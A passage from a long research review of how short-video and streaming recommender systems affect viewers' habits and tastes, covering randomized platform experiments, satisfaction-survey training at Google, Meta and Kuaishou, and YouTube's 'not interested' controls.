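These results fit the view that people's own choices contribute a good deal to what looks like a narrowing feed. But the real viewers had been choosing from YouTube's recommendations, in some cases for years. Their histories don't show what they would have watched without recommendations, and the comparison treats any tastes they had acquired by then as their own. Even a person who always picks the most partisan of 30 suggestions depends on the recommender to supply it. The experiment took place in early 2023 and compressed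 months of viewing into two or three days. It covered politics on desktop computers, so its findings may not apply to short-video feeds on phones, where watch time determines more of what people see.

### What scripted accounts leave out

The scripted accounts in the TikTok audits responded to every matching video in the same way for days, while a person might tire of gaming, for example, and skip the fortieth video, search for something else or close the app. This would give the recommender a weaker and more mixed signal, so the audits may overstate how concentrated an ordinary feed becomes. They could also understate it, because someone with a new enthusiasm may search for it every day and follow dozens of creators.

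Whether people use the app or the website also matters. Kaplan and colleagues built their audit around TikTok's phone app because most earlier work had used the website. Time is another limit, since fifteen days is long for an audit but short compared with the years many people have spent on these platforms.

All these measures also cover subjects, hashtags or political leanings, not how good viewers think their feeds are. Someone who loves to cook may be delighted with a feed that is 70% cooking. Another person's feed could get worse without looking narrower. If it filled up with arguments about parking, football and wedding seating plans, the hashtags would be as varied as before, even if the viewer later regretted watching every video.

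These audits can detect feed drift but not preference drift, because a scripted account's interests stay fixed. Researchers have to study human users to learn whether a feed changes what they want.

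## Do viewers' own tastes and habits change?

People's viewing changes within days when their feed changes, but it is much harder to show that their tastes have changed too. In the largest experiments so far, platforms randomly gave people different recommendations and recorded what they watched. None of the published results compares people's choices once everyone has the same feed again, so they don't establish whether tastes changed. They suggest that people can keep their existing interests after a month of being shown fewer videos that match them, and that a small change to a feed can alter viewing for weeks.

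### Telling a new taste from a new feed

Someone who watches three crime dramas in a row may be watching the third because the first two gave them a taste for the genre, or because they have loved crime dramas for years. Economists have struggled for decades to tell these explanations apart. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), a study of Netflix, uses a statistical model that lets a person's tastes shift with their viewing history, but the researchers say they were more interested in modelling that shift than in separating the two explanations.

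An experiment can separate a change in viewers' tastes from a change in what their feeds offer by assigning feeds at random and later making them equal again. Suppose researchers give one group a feed with 60% argument videos for three months and another group a feed with 20%. By the end, the first group spends 55% of its viewing time on argument videos and the second 18%. That gap is weak evidence of a difference in taste, because the first group's feed had three times the share of argument videos.

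The researchers then offer everyone the same list of videos, 40% of which show arguments. If both groups spend 37% of their time on arguments, their tastes are probably still alike. If one group spends 44% and the other 37%, the earlier feeds have probably caused some preference drift. A second test a month later would show whether the drift lasts.

The list has to be fixed, because a personalised feed would respond to each person's history and the groups' feeds would soon differ again. Researchers also have to keep track of people who leave. If a feed full of arguments drives away everyone who hates them, the remaining viewers will like arguments more on average, even if nobody's taste has changed.

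Researchers could instead give everyone the same survey, asking what they want to watch or what they think about a subject. Survey answers depend less on the current feed than viewing does, although people may describe their tastes by recalling what they have been watching.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms promoted clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Most of the clips were under 30 seconds long. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied the effects in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

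The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign and left the rest with the normal feed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the reminders' ranking scores for people in the campaign group. The bonus stopped once a person had received one reminder, so it directly changed at most one video in a feed that typically shows about 400 a day. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group, all active on the first day.

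About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the whole campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall.

The bonus could not affect people who never opened the app at night, and their use was the same in both groups. The bonus also did not apply to live streams, and time spent on them did not change. These checks make it likely that the campaign caused the increase.

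If all the extra viewing came from people who received a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by an amount equal to 93% of the average, which would be an extraordinary effect for one clip. However, the average includes the third of users who never opened the app at night, so the rise was probably much smaller as a share of what these people usually watched at that hour.

The effect outlasted the campaign. Late-night use was 13.8% higher during the campaign week, 6.9% higher the week after and still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, though some of those weekly differences were barely statistically significant. After that, the gap was too small to detect.

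Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated many people's interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign supplied some. Their model of this process can be written as:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true interest

Here ω is the weight of the new evidence. Because updating takes resources, the system changes the feed only if its estimate would move by more than some threshold. For example, suppose the system estimates that celebrity videos should fill 2% of someone's feed, while 6% would suit them best, and the threshold is 1 percentage point. If ω is 0.1 under ordinary viewing, the estimate would move by only 0.4 points, so the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate would move by 2 points, and the share of celebrity videos rises to 4%.

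The model assumes that the viewer's true interest stays at 6% throughout. Only because of this assumption can it explain a lasting rise in viewing without any change of taste.

The feeds changed as the model predicts. The researchers compared the two groups' feeds across 38 video categories and found that categories common in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign tended to gain a larger share of recommendations. The table shows the difference between the campaign and control groups in the number of videos they saw and played over the eight weeks after the campaign.

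| Category | Videos recommended | Videos played |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +6.8% | +8.8% |
| Anime and comics | +4.2% | +4.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +2.1% | +3.3% |
| Comedy | +2.1% | +2.5% |
| Food | +0.3% | +1.0% |
| Books | −0.8% | −0.6% |

The number of videos a person plays in a category is the number the system recommends multiplied by the share of those that the person plays. Roughly four-fifths of the increase in plays of gaming videos came from feed drift, meaning that the system recommended more of them.

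The remaining fifth is harder to interpret. People in the campaign group became more likely to play recommended videos in almost every category, which could mean they had become keener on watching. Luo and colleagues instead think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They point out that the increase was no larger in the categories closest to celebrity entertainment, where it should have been larger if the reminders had worked like an advertisement for celebrities. They cannot fully rule out that the reminders made people like the platform more in general, but viewing of live streams did not change, which is evidence against that explanation.

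Some of the evidence for their explanation is weaker than it looks. If the system had detected a hidden interest in celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained at least as much as neighbouring categories, but games gained far more. The researchers also report that the share of celebrity videos rose most among people whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of them, as the model predicts. But the rises were only 1.1% and 1.7% of a small share, and none of the published differences between these groups is statistically significant. It is also surprising that the system could infer so much about a person from their response to one clip.

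Luo and colleagues argue against habit as the explanation because the mix of videos changed, whereas a habit would have made people repeat their old viewing patterns. This doesn't rule out a new habit of watching at 2 a.m., which a person can acquire while the system also changes what it shows them. The increase lasted longest at night, when such a habit would be most visible. Allcott and colleagues' *Digital Addiction* experiment found that a few weeks of reduced phone use could lower later use, so a week of staying up might have the opposite effect. But the recommender takes the time of day into account, so it could instead have learned what keeps people watching at night.

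The published data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the two groups' feeds still differed in the eighth week. The platform could have tested for a habit by giving a random sample from both groups the same unpersonalised videos after the campaign. If the campaign group had still watched more at night, the cause would probably have been a change in the viewers themselves.

The experiment shows most clearly that people's behaviour retrained the recommender. Luo and colleagues describe the new feed as better matched to its viewers, but they infer this from the extra viewing. Nobody asked viewers whether they were glad to have stayed up, and the researchers accept that the effect on people's welfare is unknown.

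The campaign may have worked as intended for some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, the campaign group spent slightly less time on it late at night than the control group, though the difference was close to what chance could produce.

### Taking personalisation away

If a taste lasts only while the feed keeps supplying matching content, it should fade when the supply stops. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) offers some evidence from a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million users, which Kalra calls TipTop to conceal its identity. On 10 February 2023 the platform replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million people with random posts, while a comparison group of about 6 million kept the usual ranking. The experiment lasted until the end of the year, but the published results on usage cover only the first month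 and 231,814 active users who read posts in Hindi.

For the random feed, TipTop replaced the numbers representing each person's tastes with random ones close to the average, so everyone gradually saw roughly the mix of posts an average user would see. People with unusual feeds saw the biggest change.

Kalra focused on toxic posts, especially political ones attacking India's Muslim minority. People with the usual ranking saw an average of 19 toxic posts in the month, and people with random feeds saw 27% fewer. Among people whose feeds had previously been the most toxic, those given random feeds saw 49% fewer than the 38 posts seen by those with the usual ranking. Among people whose feeds had been the least toxic, those given random feeds saw about 13, compared with 10 for those with the usual ranking.

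People also spent 35% less time on the platform, down from about seven hours in the month, and viewed 14% fewer posts. People with the most toxic feeds before the experiment cut back the most, viewing 23% fewer posts of all kinds. In a later survey, they reported spending more time on other apps.

The abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* attributes the fall in toxic exposure mainly to these people using the platform less. But on average, people saw about 14% fewer posts and the toxic share of those posts fell by about 15%, so the two changes seem to have contributed more evenly.

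Among people whose feeds were changed, the number of toxic posts shared fell by 20%, a smaller drop than in the number seen. When they saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it than people with the usual feed, and this increase was largest among those whose feeds had been the most toxic before. Kalra concludes that people seek out what they already like.

A month of seeing fewer toxic posts showed no sign of weakening people's interest in them. But the higher sharing rate doesn't necessarily mean their interest grew. TipTop's users often forward posts to friends on WhatsApp. When fewer angry political posts appear, someone who likes to send a couple a week has to share a larger proportion of those they see to keep doing so, even if the person is no angrier than before.

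To estimate how much exposure affects sharing, Kalra uses this formula:

toxic share of posts shared = (toxic share of posts seen)^θ × (person's taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)

The parameter θ measures how much the mix of content people see affects the mix they share. It ranges from 0, where only their own taste matters, to 1, where they share whatever mix they see. Kalra estimates it at 0.16, which implies that halving the proportion of toxic content in someone's feed would reduce the proportion in what they share by only about 10%.

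The estimate treats people's behaviour before the experiment as a fixed taste. The average user in the sample had opened their account in 2022, so many had already spent months with a personalised feed. Any interest the feed had created would count as the person's own, as in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' YouTube study, so the experiment can show that a taste persists but not where it came from.

People who had previously seen very little toxic content saw more of it with the random feed but did not share more of it. This is some evidence that exposure does not create a taste for such content. But they saw only about three more toxic posts in a month, far fewer than a real feed could show someone who had begun to respond to them.

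Of the evidence here, the later survey comes closest to meeting the standard for preference drift, because it asked the same questions of people who had been assigned to different feeds for nearly 11 months. Kalra's team surveyed more than 8,000 randomly selected users and found no difference in political attitudes between the groups after the experiment. The survey was large enough to rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points.

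The evidence from this experiment is reassuring about politics, but it doesn't cover people's tastes in videos. About 40% of people responded to the telephone surveys. Many people with random feeds had also used the app less or switched to other apps, so what they saw over the 11 months may have differed from what the comparison group saw by much less than the difference in feeds suggests.

Kalra also collected usage data for January to March 2024, after the random feeds had ended. The published analysis doesn't use these data to compare the groups' viewing, though they could provide a better test than the first month's results. If people who had spent most of a year with random posts quickly went back to the same kinds of content as everyone else, this would be strong evidence that their tastes had lasted. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the platform would be personalising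 the two groups' feeds from different histories.

### A single session of slanted videos

The platform experiments mostly measured behaviour while users' feeds still differed. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead measured people's opinions after they had finished watching. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site they built to look like YouTube. Changing the recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" had little effect on people's opinions.

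An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), explains how the experiments worked. People first answered questions about politics. A week later they watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two recommenders. One mostly suggested videos from the same political side as the video they had just watched, and the other offered an equal mix of both sides. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their views again.

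The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they spent on the site, but barely changed their opinions. Someone who saw only the viewing log might have concluded that people were becoming more extreme.

Both groups answered the same questions after their feeds had stopped, so the design meets an important part of the standard. Its main weakness is that participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Few people would expect that to create a lasting habit. The researchers say that their results don't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

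Opinions and tastes can also change separately. A person could watch five videos about gun control and keep the same opinion, but develop a new interest in watching more of them. The researchers could have tested for this by inviting everyone back a week later and offering them all the same selection of political and non-political videos.

A longer experiment on X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), did find an effect on people's feelings. Researchers used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They changed how prominently these posts appeared in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Seeing more or fewer of these posts changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point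 scale.

The longer exposure may explain why this experiment found an effect when the video experiments found so little. But this experiment also covered hostile posts instead of policy videos, and took place during an election. It shows that a feed can change how people feel about others in less than two weeks, at least slightly, but not that they developed a taste for hostile posts.

### Two months of better recommendations

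Netflix ran a much larger experiment on video, with 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compares subscribers whose recommender stayed unchanged with subscribers whose recommender received every improvement Netflix made during that time. These included changes to the model and to the weights for actions such as playing a title or giving it a thumbs up.

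People with the improved recommender watched 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles. Their viewing also shifted from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, while the least popular half of the catalogue gained very little.

The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of all plays and adding the squares. If ten titles each get a tenth of the plays, the score is 0.10. If one title gets half and the other nine divide the rest equally, it is about 0.28. The improved recommender lowered this score by 1.2% for plays and 5.7% for recommendations.

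This is some evidence against the idea that better recommendations inevitably push everyone towards the same few hits. It is weaker evidence about individuals, whose own viewing could still have narrowed. The rise in distinct titles per person suggests that it didn't, although those titles could all be of one kind, such as baking contests.

Netflix also checked whether people liked what they found. Viewers watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. However, the share of plays that reached half an hour fell slightly, as did the share of ratings that were positive. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that people liked these somewhat less.

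The increase in viewing held steady or grew over the 60 days. Viewers could have developed a taste for the recommended titles, but the recommender also kept improving throughout, which could produce the same pattern. Aridor and colleagues report no later period in which both groups had the same recommendations, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by 16%. On TipTop, random posts reduced time spent by 35%. The figures are not directly comparable, since the Netflix estimate comes from a model and Netflix viewers can search for a title or continue a series. But neither drop would mean that people had lost interest in what they used to watch.

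Luo and colleagues, Kalra, and Aridor and colleagues all interpret their results with models in which viewers' tastes stay fixed while the recommendations change. Because these models leave out changes of taste, they can't provide evidence that such changes don't happen. Fixed tastes are still often the simpler explanation for a result, and perhaps the better one over a few weeks. Simulations of preference drift, such as those by Carroll and colleagues, assume instead that tastes change.

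### What a longer experiment would need

The most serious gap is the lack of evidence about effects over months or years. Many people use a short-video app every day for years, but the published usage results from these experiments cover periods from a single session to about nine weeks, too short to detect a habit that takes six months to form. The TipTop participants with random feeds could have provided evidence over 11 months, but the published usage results include only one month of their data.

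A platform could fill this gap using mostly existing methods. It could randomly assign volunteers to either its usual ranking or one that gives less weight to watch time for six months, then offer everyone the same fixed selection of videos for a week. The selection would have to include videos that neither ranking had favoured, since people may choose familiar ones because they recognise them. Repeating the test three months later would help to show whether any change in taste had lasted.

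The experiment would need to be large, because the effects could be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to complete the study, or about 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many, but academics would find it much harder, particularly if they had to keep people on a purpose-built app for half a year.

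None of these experiments was designed to study children. Results from adults may not apply to them, because an adult often already has established interests, whereas a ten-year-old may still be discovering theirs. Someone who has watched short videos since early childhood may have no earlier tastes for researchers to compare with their current ones. A long experiment on children would also raise harder questions about consent. Researchers could reduce the risk by comparing the usual feed with one designed to be less compelling, but they would still need to measure the effects on sleep and schoolwork as well as on viewing.

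The experiments also provide very little evidence about how viewers judge quality. Netflix's ratings are the closest to an endorsement, but they come only from people who answered a prompt after watching. Kalra collected survey answers about mental health at the end of the TipTop experiment but left them for later work. Neither the sleep-reminder experiment nor the published results from TipTop include viewers' own judgements of whether their time was well spent.

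It would not be enough to ask viewers only at the end of a study whether they are glad they found what they now watch, because someone who has come to love watching arguments may sincerely say yes. Researchers could also ask people at the start what they hope to be watching in six months, then ask them at the end what they think of both that hope and the outcome. Someone who had hoped to learn to cook, and now watches two hours of arguments a night, might say that they had changed their mind or that they had been unable to stop.

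## What happens when platforms train on stated satisfaction?

Some platforms ask viewers what they thought of a video and train the recommender on the answers. Google, Meta and Kuaishou have each published a live test, and negative feedback fell slightly in all three. Only Kuaishou reported total watch time, which rose. These tests suggest that a platform can please its viewers a little more without reducing watch time. They don't show what a platform does when viewers would be happier watching less.

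### From a few answers to a ranking score

The platform first picks a small sample of views and asks those viewers a question. Engineers then train a model to predict the answer from what the platform knows about the viewer and the video. The model can predict the answer for every other view, including views of videos that nobody has rated. The ranker either adds this prediction to its score or learns from it during training.

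Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, explain how Meta did this for a video feed. Their model estimates the probability, p, that a viewer would answer a survey question favourably. The system then adjusts the video's ranking score:

- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
- If p is in between, it leaves the score alone.

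Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.5. An argument clip has a score of 1.00 and a p of 0.18, so it drops to 0.90. A cookery clip has a score of 0.90 and a p of 0.80, so it rises to 1.10 and overtakes the argument clip. With an α of 0.01 and a β of 0.05, the argument clip would stay ahead. Meta has not published its values, so outsiders can't tell how often the survey changes what people see.

### Valued watch time at YouTube

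A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw (2019), for *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". The company judged satisfaction by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

Bergen and Shaw also learned from unnamed sources that YouTube had introduced two internal measures. One was the total time people spent on the site, including on comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. YouTube had not decided how to calculate it and declined to comment. The company also wanted videos that advertisers and the wider public would find acceptable, so "quality" may have meant something other than the viewer's own judgement.

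Cristos Goodrow's 2021 post for YouTube, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, describes "valued watchtime", a measure based on viewers' ratings. YouTube asks people to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. A model predicts ratings for viewers who weren't asked, and engineers check its predictions against survey responses held out of its training. Goodrow admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or improving his cooking.

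Valued watch time improves on watch time, but it is still a total. Suppose one feed keeps a viewer for 20 minutes, all on videos she would rate four or five stars. Another keeps her for 90 minutes, 40 of them on such videos. The second feed scores twice as high, even though she didn't value the other 50 minutes. YouTube has no reason to prefer the first feed unless it counts those 50 minutes against the second in some other way.

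In his post, Goodrow doesn't report any test of valued watch time or give its weight in the ranking. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, disputes that YouTube optimises for satisfaction. It argues that the platform still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers. Google's 2019 account of YouTube's multitask ranker isn't enough to resolve the dispute, because it omits the weights.

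The dispute reached a Los Angeles court in February 2026, in a trial over whether YouTube and Meta had deliberately designed their platforms to encourage compulsive use. Goodrow testified that YouTube was "not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. The plaintiff's lawyer confronted him with a goal the company had set more than a decade earlier, to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. The goal shows what YouTube wanted before its stated change of direction, but it is weaker evidence of how YouTube ranks videos today. YouTube appealed against the jury's verdict in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

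### Google's month-long test

The first detailed test was *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The Google researchers began by comparing behaviour on a large, unnamed platform with more than two million survey ratings. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but people with similar completion rates gave quite different ratings, so the surveys contained information that completion rates did not.

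About 2% of people responded to the surveys. The researchers trained a model to predict whether someone would give a rating of four or five, then used it to change the reward for a system that picks candidates:

reward = engagement × predicted probability of satisfaction

In the live test, this formula reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. This may be because the formula can still favour longer views that are less likely to satisfy. For example, a 10-minute view with a 90% chance of satisfaction scores 9 points, while a 20-minute view with a 60% chance scores 12. The researchers got better results by giving no reward when the predicted probability was below 75%, which would cut the longer view's score to zero and leave the shorter view's at 9.

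The new version ran for over a month against one trained on engagement alone. Five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, and ratings of one or two stars fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53% and dislikes fell by 1.11%, which is supporting evidence because the satisfaction model was not trained on either.

With so few survey answers, the researchers' main measure also relied on predictions, though from a separate model. By this measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. They didn't report the change in total engagement, which could have been a small rise or a small fall. Assuming the two categories cover all engagement, the total fell if more than about a fifth of it was unsatisfying to begin with, and rose otherwise.

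### Kuaishou's one-tap questionnaire

In January 2026 Li and colleagues published a newer method, which trains Kuaishou's ranker on answers to its "Are you satisfied with this video?" questionnaire, shown on about 0.5% of views. The main technical difficulty is that behavioural data could easily outweigh the few answers.

The researchers add a small, separate set of weights to the model that learns only from the questionnaire answers. The main ranker can use their output, but its training on behaviour can't change them. A satisfaction network built on the same weights learns to rank videos that satisfied people above videos that didn't.

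The last step transfers this to the main ranker by a method called direct preference optimisation, which engineers developed for training language models on human preferences. It takes one video marked "Satisfied" and one marked "Dissatisfied", and trains the main ranker to increase this margin:

margin = log(main score of satisfying video / main score of the other) − log(the same ratio from the satisfaction network)

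If the main ranker scores both videos at 0.5 and the satisfaction network scores them at 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is log(1) − log(2), or about −0.69. Training then pushes the main ranker to move its two scores apart. Only the main ranker's score determines what viewers see, and the ranker continues to learn from their behaviour. In tests on past data, giving the questionnaire more weight improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse.

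Kuaishou tried the system for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic, in two different parts of its service:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

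Watch time rose in both settings because people watched more videos. The average time per video fell slightly, by about 0.07% in the first setting and 0.38% in the second.

Li and colleagues take the results as a sign of lasting value to users, but a week is too short to show that. The old ranker also lacked the extra weights, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model. They could have checked this by training the same extra weights on likes instead of answers.

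### Training for return visits

Meta's researchers instead asked some viewers, straight after a video, how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like it. They asked others, "Was this video worth your time?" The surveys covered 18 countries and drew about 64,000 answers to the first question and 76,000 to the second. Unlike Kuaishou's questionnaire, they could also appear after a video that the viewer had skipped.

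Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict who would return the next day. Their model, which used past behaviour and other data, was right 78% of the time. Adding people's answers about returning raised this to 83%, but adding their answers about whether the video was worth their time made no difference.

This result counts against using return visits as a proxy for endorsement. The question about time comes closer than the other to asking for a considered judgement, but a platform that trained on next-day return would have little reason to use the answers. Worthwhile videos may still bring people back, since one video is a small part of a day's viewing and next-day return is a very short-term measure. Answers to the question about returning may also partly reflect habit, because someone who opens the app every morning will expect to return whatever they have just watched, although the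 model controlled for the previous 28 days of use.

In a 14-day live test of the score adjustment, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Skips fell by 0.188% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show a longer-term benefit to users.

A platform can also train on return visits, which it can measure without surveying users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, that links the items people save to their later visits and favours items likely to bring them back. The system raised the number of active users by 0.1%. But *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative.

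Some researchers use "satisfaction" to mean a target based only on behaviour. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) rewards a short-video recommender for a weighted sum of play time, completion, likes and other actions. Its designers set the weights by studying how each action relates to the time people later spend in the app. Under this definition, a video is satisfying if it produces the kind of behaviour that precedes more time in the app.

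The timing of visits may be more informative than their number. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model of when events happen to separate utility from engagement. An impulse to reopen the app should fade quickly, whereas a useful cookery lesson may bring someone back weeks later, when they next want to cook. If two feeds produce the same number of visits tonight but only one still produces extra visits next month, that one has probably been more useful, although a strong habit could also explain the later visits.

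*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models return times with a simple rule in which a person's rate of use rises if the value of what they watch exceeds a natural rate of decay, and falls if it doesn't. Under this rule alone, a good enough feed would make people visit more and more often forever. The model therefore adds a level of interest that falls during long use, so a platform that plans ahead may gain by suggesting a break.

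### Recommending things the viewer hasn't tried

Exploration can reveal preferences that viewers have no chance to show in their current feed. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a system that recommends two items at a time, each either popular or niche, to a person who picks the better one. Suppose a popular video is worth 2 points to everyone, while a video about bookbinding is worth 5 points to one viewer in ten and nothing to the rest. If the system offers two popular videos, everyone watches one, and the system never identifies the viewers who prefer bookbinding. If it offers one of each, everyone still watches one video, but the average value rises from 2 points to 2.3.

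The example understates the downside of exploration, because viewers who don't want the bookbinding video can still choose the popular one. On a feed that plays one video at a time, nine in ten viewers would have to swipe past the bookbinding video first. Pinterest's experience suggests that exploration can noticeably reduce engagement. When its engineers made recommendations more diverse in earlier experiments, clicks and saves fell by more than 1%.

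### Who answers, and when

The few people who answer a survey may not be typical. Suppose half of all viewers are satisfied, and 3% of satisfied viewers answer compared with 1% of the others. Three-quarters of the answers will be favourable. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that most of their ratings were high and suspected a similar bias. They gave low ratings three to five times as much weight in training, which helped the model to recognise them. But they then scaled its predictions back to match the mix of answers they had received, so the weighting did not correct for who had chosen to respond.

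Meta's researchers weighted survey answers to allow for differences in age, region and how much people used the platform. The weighting helps if those are the differences that matter, but it can't correct for a bad mood that the platform has no record of. YouTube's check against held-back answers has a similar gap, because those answers also come from people who responded.

Some responses express loyalty or protest. Bergen and Shaw report that committed fans tend to like a star's videos and rate them highly in surveys, even when critics find the videos troubling. YouTube's solution is to overrule satisfaction in some cases, such as by refusing to promote flat-earth videos however happy they make their viewers. YouTube objects to the videos' effects, but that doesn't mean fans regret watching them. Coordinated protests are a more direct problem, since someone who marks down a video to punish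 the company isn't describing how they felt about watching it.

The timing of the question may matter more than any of this. Kuaishou asks during the video and Meta asks immediately after it, when the viewer may still be acting on impulse. Both also ask about one video at a time, rather than whether the viewer would prefer another video or going to bed, so even a full set of answers would not show that a viewer wished they had stopped earlier.

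Another weakness is that the predicted answers depend heavily on the behaviour they are supposed to correct. In Google's test, a viewer's history and current circumstances were as good at predicting satisfaction as all the information about the item. Predictions based on the item's identity and creator also improved considerably when the time spent on it was added. Such a model may well predict that someone who finishes every argument video is satisfied.

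The model can learn otherwise if enough people finish such videos and then rate them badly. Google's researchers found that which item a person had seen was more informative than how long they had spent on it, so their model wasn't just treating watch time as satisfaction. But with so few answers, the model has to judge most videos by their resemblance to others. It could easily miss a rare mismatch between what people watch and what they endorse, limited to a few viewers or one kind of video.

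### Do satisfaction and use rise together?

The platforms argue that their interests don't conflict with their viewers' in the long run, because people come back to a service that gives them what they want. Goodrow told the court that YouTube would regard endless scrolling as a failure, since it frustrates people who want to find something to watch quickly. His 2021 post reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Kuaishou's results, with better answers and longer viewing in the same week, are also consistent with the platforms' argument.

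These examples suggest that satisfaction and watch time don't always conflict. A feed with fewer misleading or irritating videos can be both better and harder to leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, too, longer sessions benefit the viewer when they come from more videos that the viewer wanted.

But the examples are poor evidence of how often satisfaction and watch time rise together, because companies choose which changes to keep. Suppose engineers try 100 changes that all raise satisfaction, and half of them raise watch time and half lower it. If the company launches only those that raise watch time and publishes some of them, outsiders will see the two rise together in every published case. None of the companies states such a rule. Still, the Pinterest researchers treated the loss of clicks and saves as a drawback of diversity, and a company that earns money from advertising has an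 obvious reason to treat lost viewing the same way.

Short tests can also work against the platforms' own interests. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) warns that measurements taken soon after an algorithm change are biased estimates of its long-run performance. For example, a feed that led people to watch less each evening might reduce total viewing in its first two weeks but increase it over two years, because fewer dissatisfied users quit the app. A company that judged the feed after two weeks would reject a change that was good for its viewers and its business.

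None of the published tests of satisfaction training shows a platform keeping a change that made its viewers happier but reduced the time they spent. YouTube did once accept a large, immediate loss of views, which fell by a fifth when it switched from clicks to watch time, but it did so in exchange for longer viewing.

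## Can viewers override watch time, and must platforms let them?

Viewers can try to correct the feed themselves. Suppose someone presses "not interested" on a clip of two people arguing, then ten minutes later watches a similar clip for 30 seconds before swiping. The recommender now has conflicting signals, because the viewer asked for fewer arguments but kept watching one.

Whether viewers can override watch time depends on how engineers combine it with presses of "not interested". In a hypothetical system that keeps a score for each subject, each second of viewing adds 0.05 points and each press subtracts 5. A 30-second view adds 1.5 points, so pressing "not interested" on the same video leaves the score down 3.5. Three more 30-second views on that subject add 4.5 points, so after two minutes of viewing in total, the score is 1 point higher than it was at the start, despite the press.

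The engineers could instead make a press block the subject until the viewer lifts the block. That would suit someone trying to stop watching arguments, but it would annoy someone who only meant that they had seen this clip before, or who rejected a sailing video last year and has since bought a boat. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the press probably comes from system 2 and the lingering may come from system 1. That is a reason to favour the press, although lingering can also show a real change of mind.

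### Pressing the button on YouTube

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*, the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group of volunteers: a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In a control group, it sent nothing.

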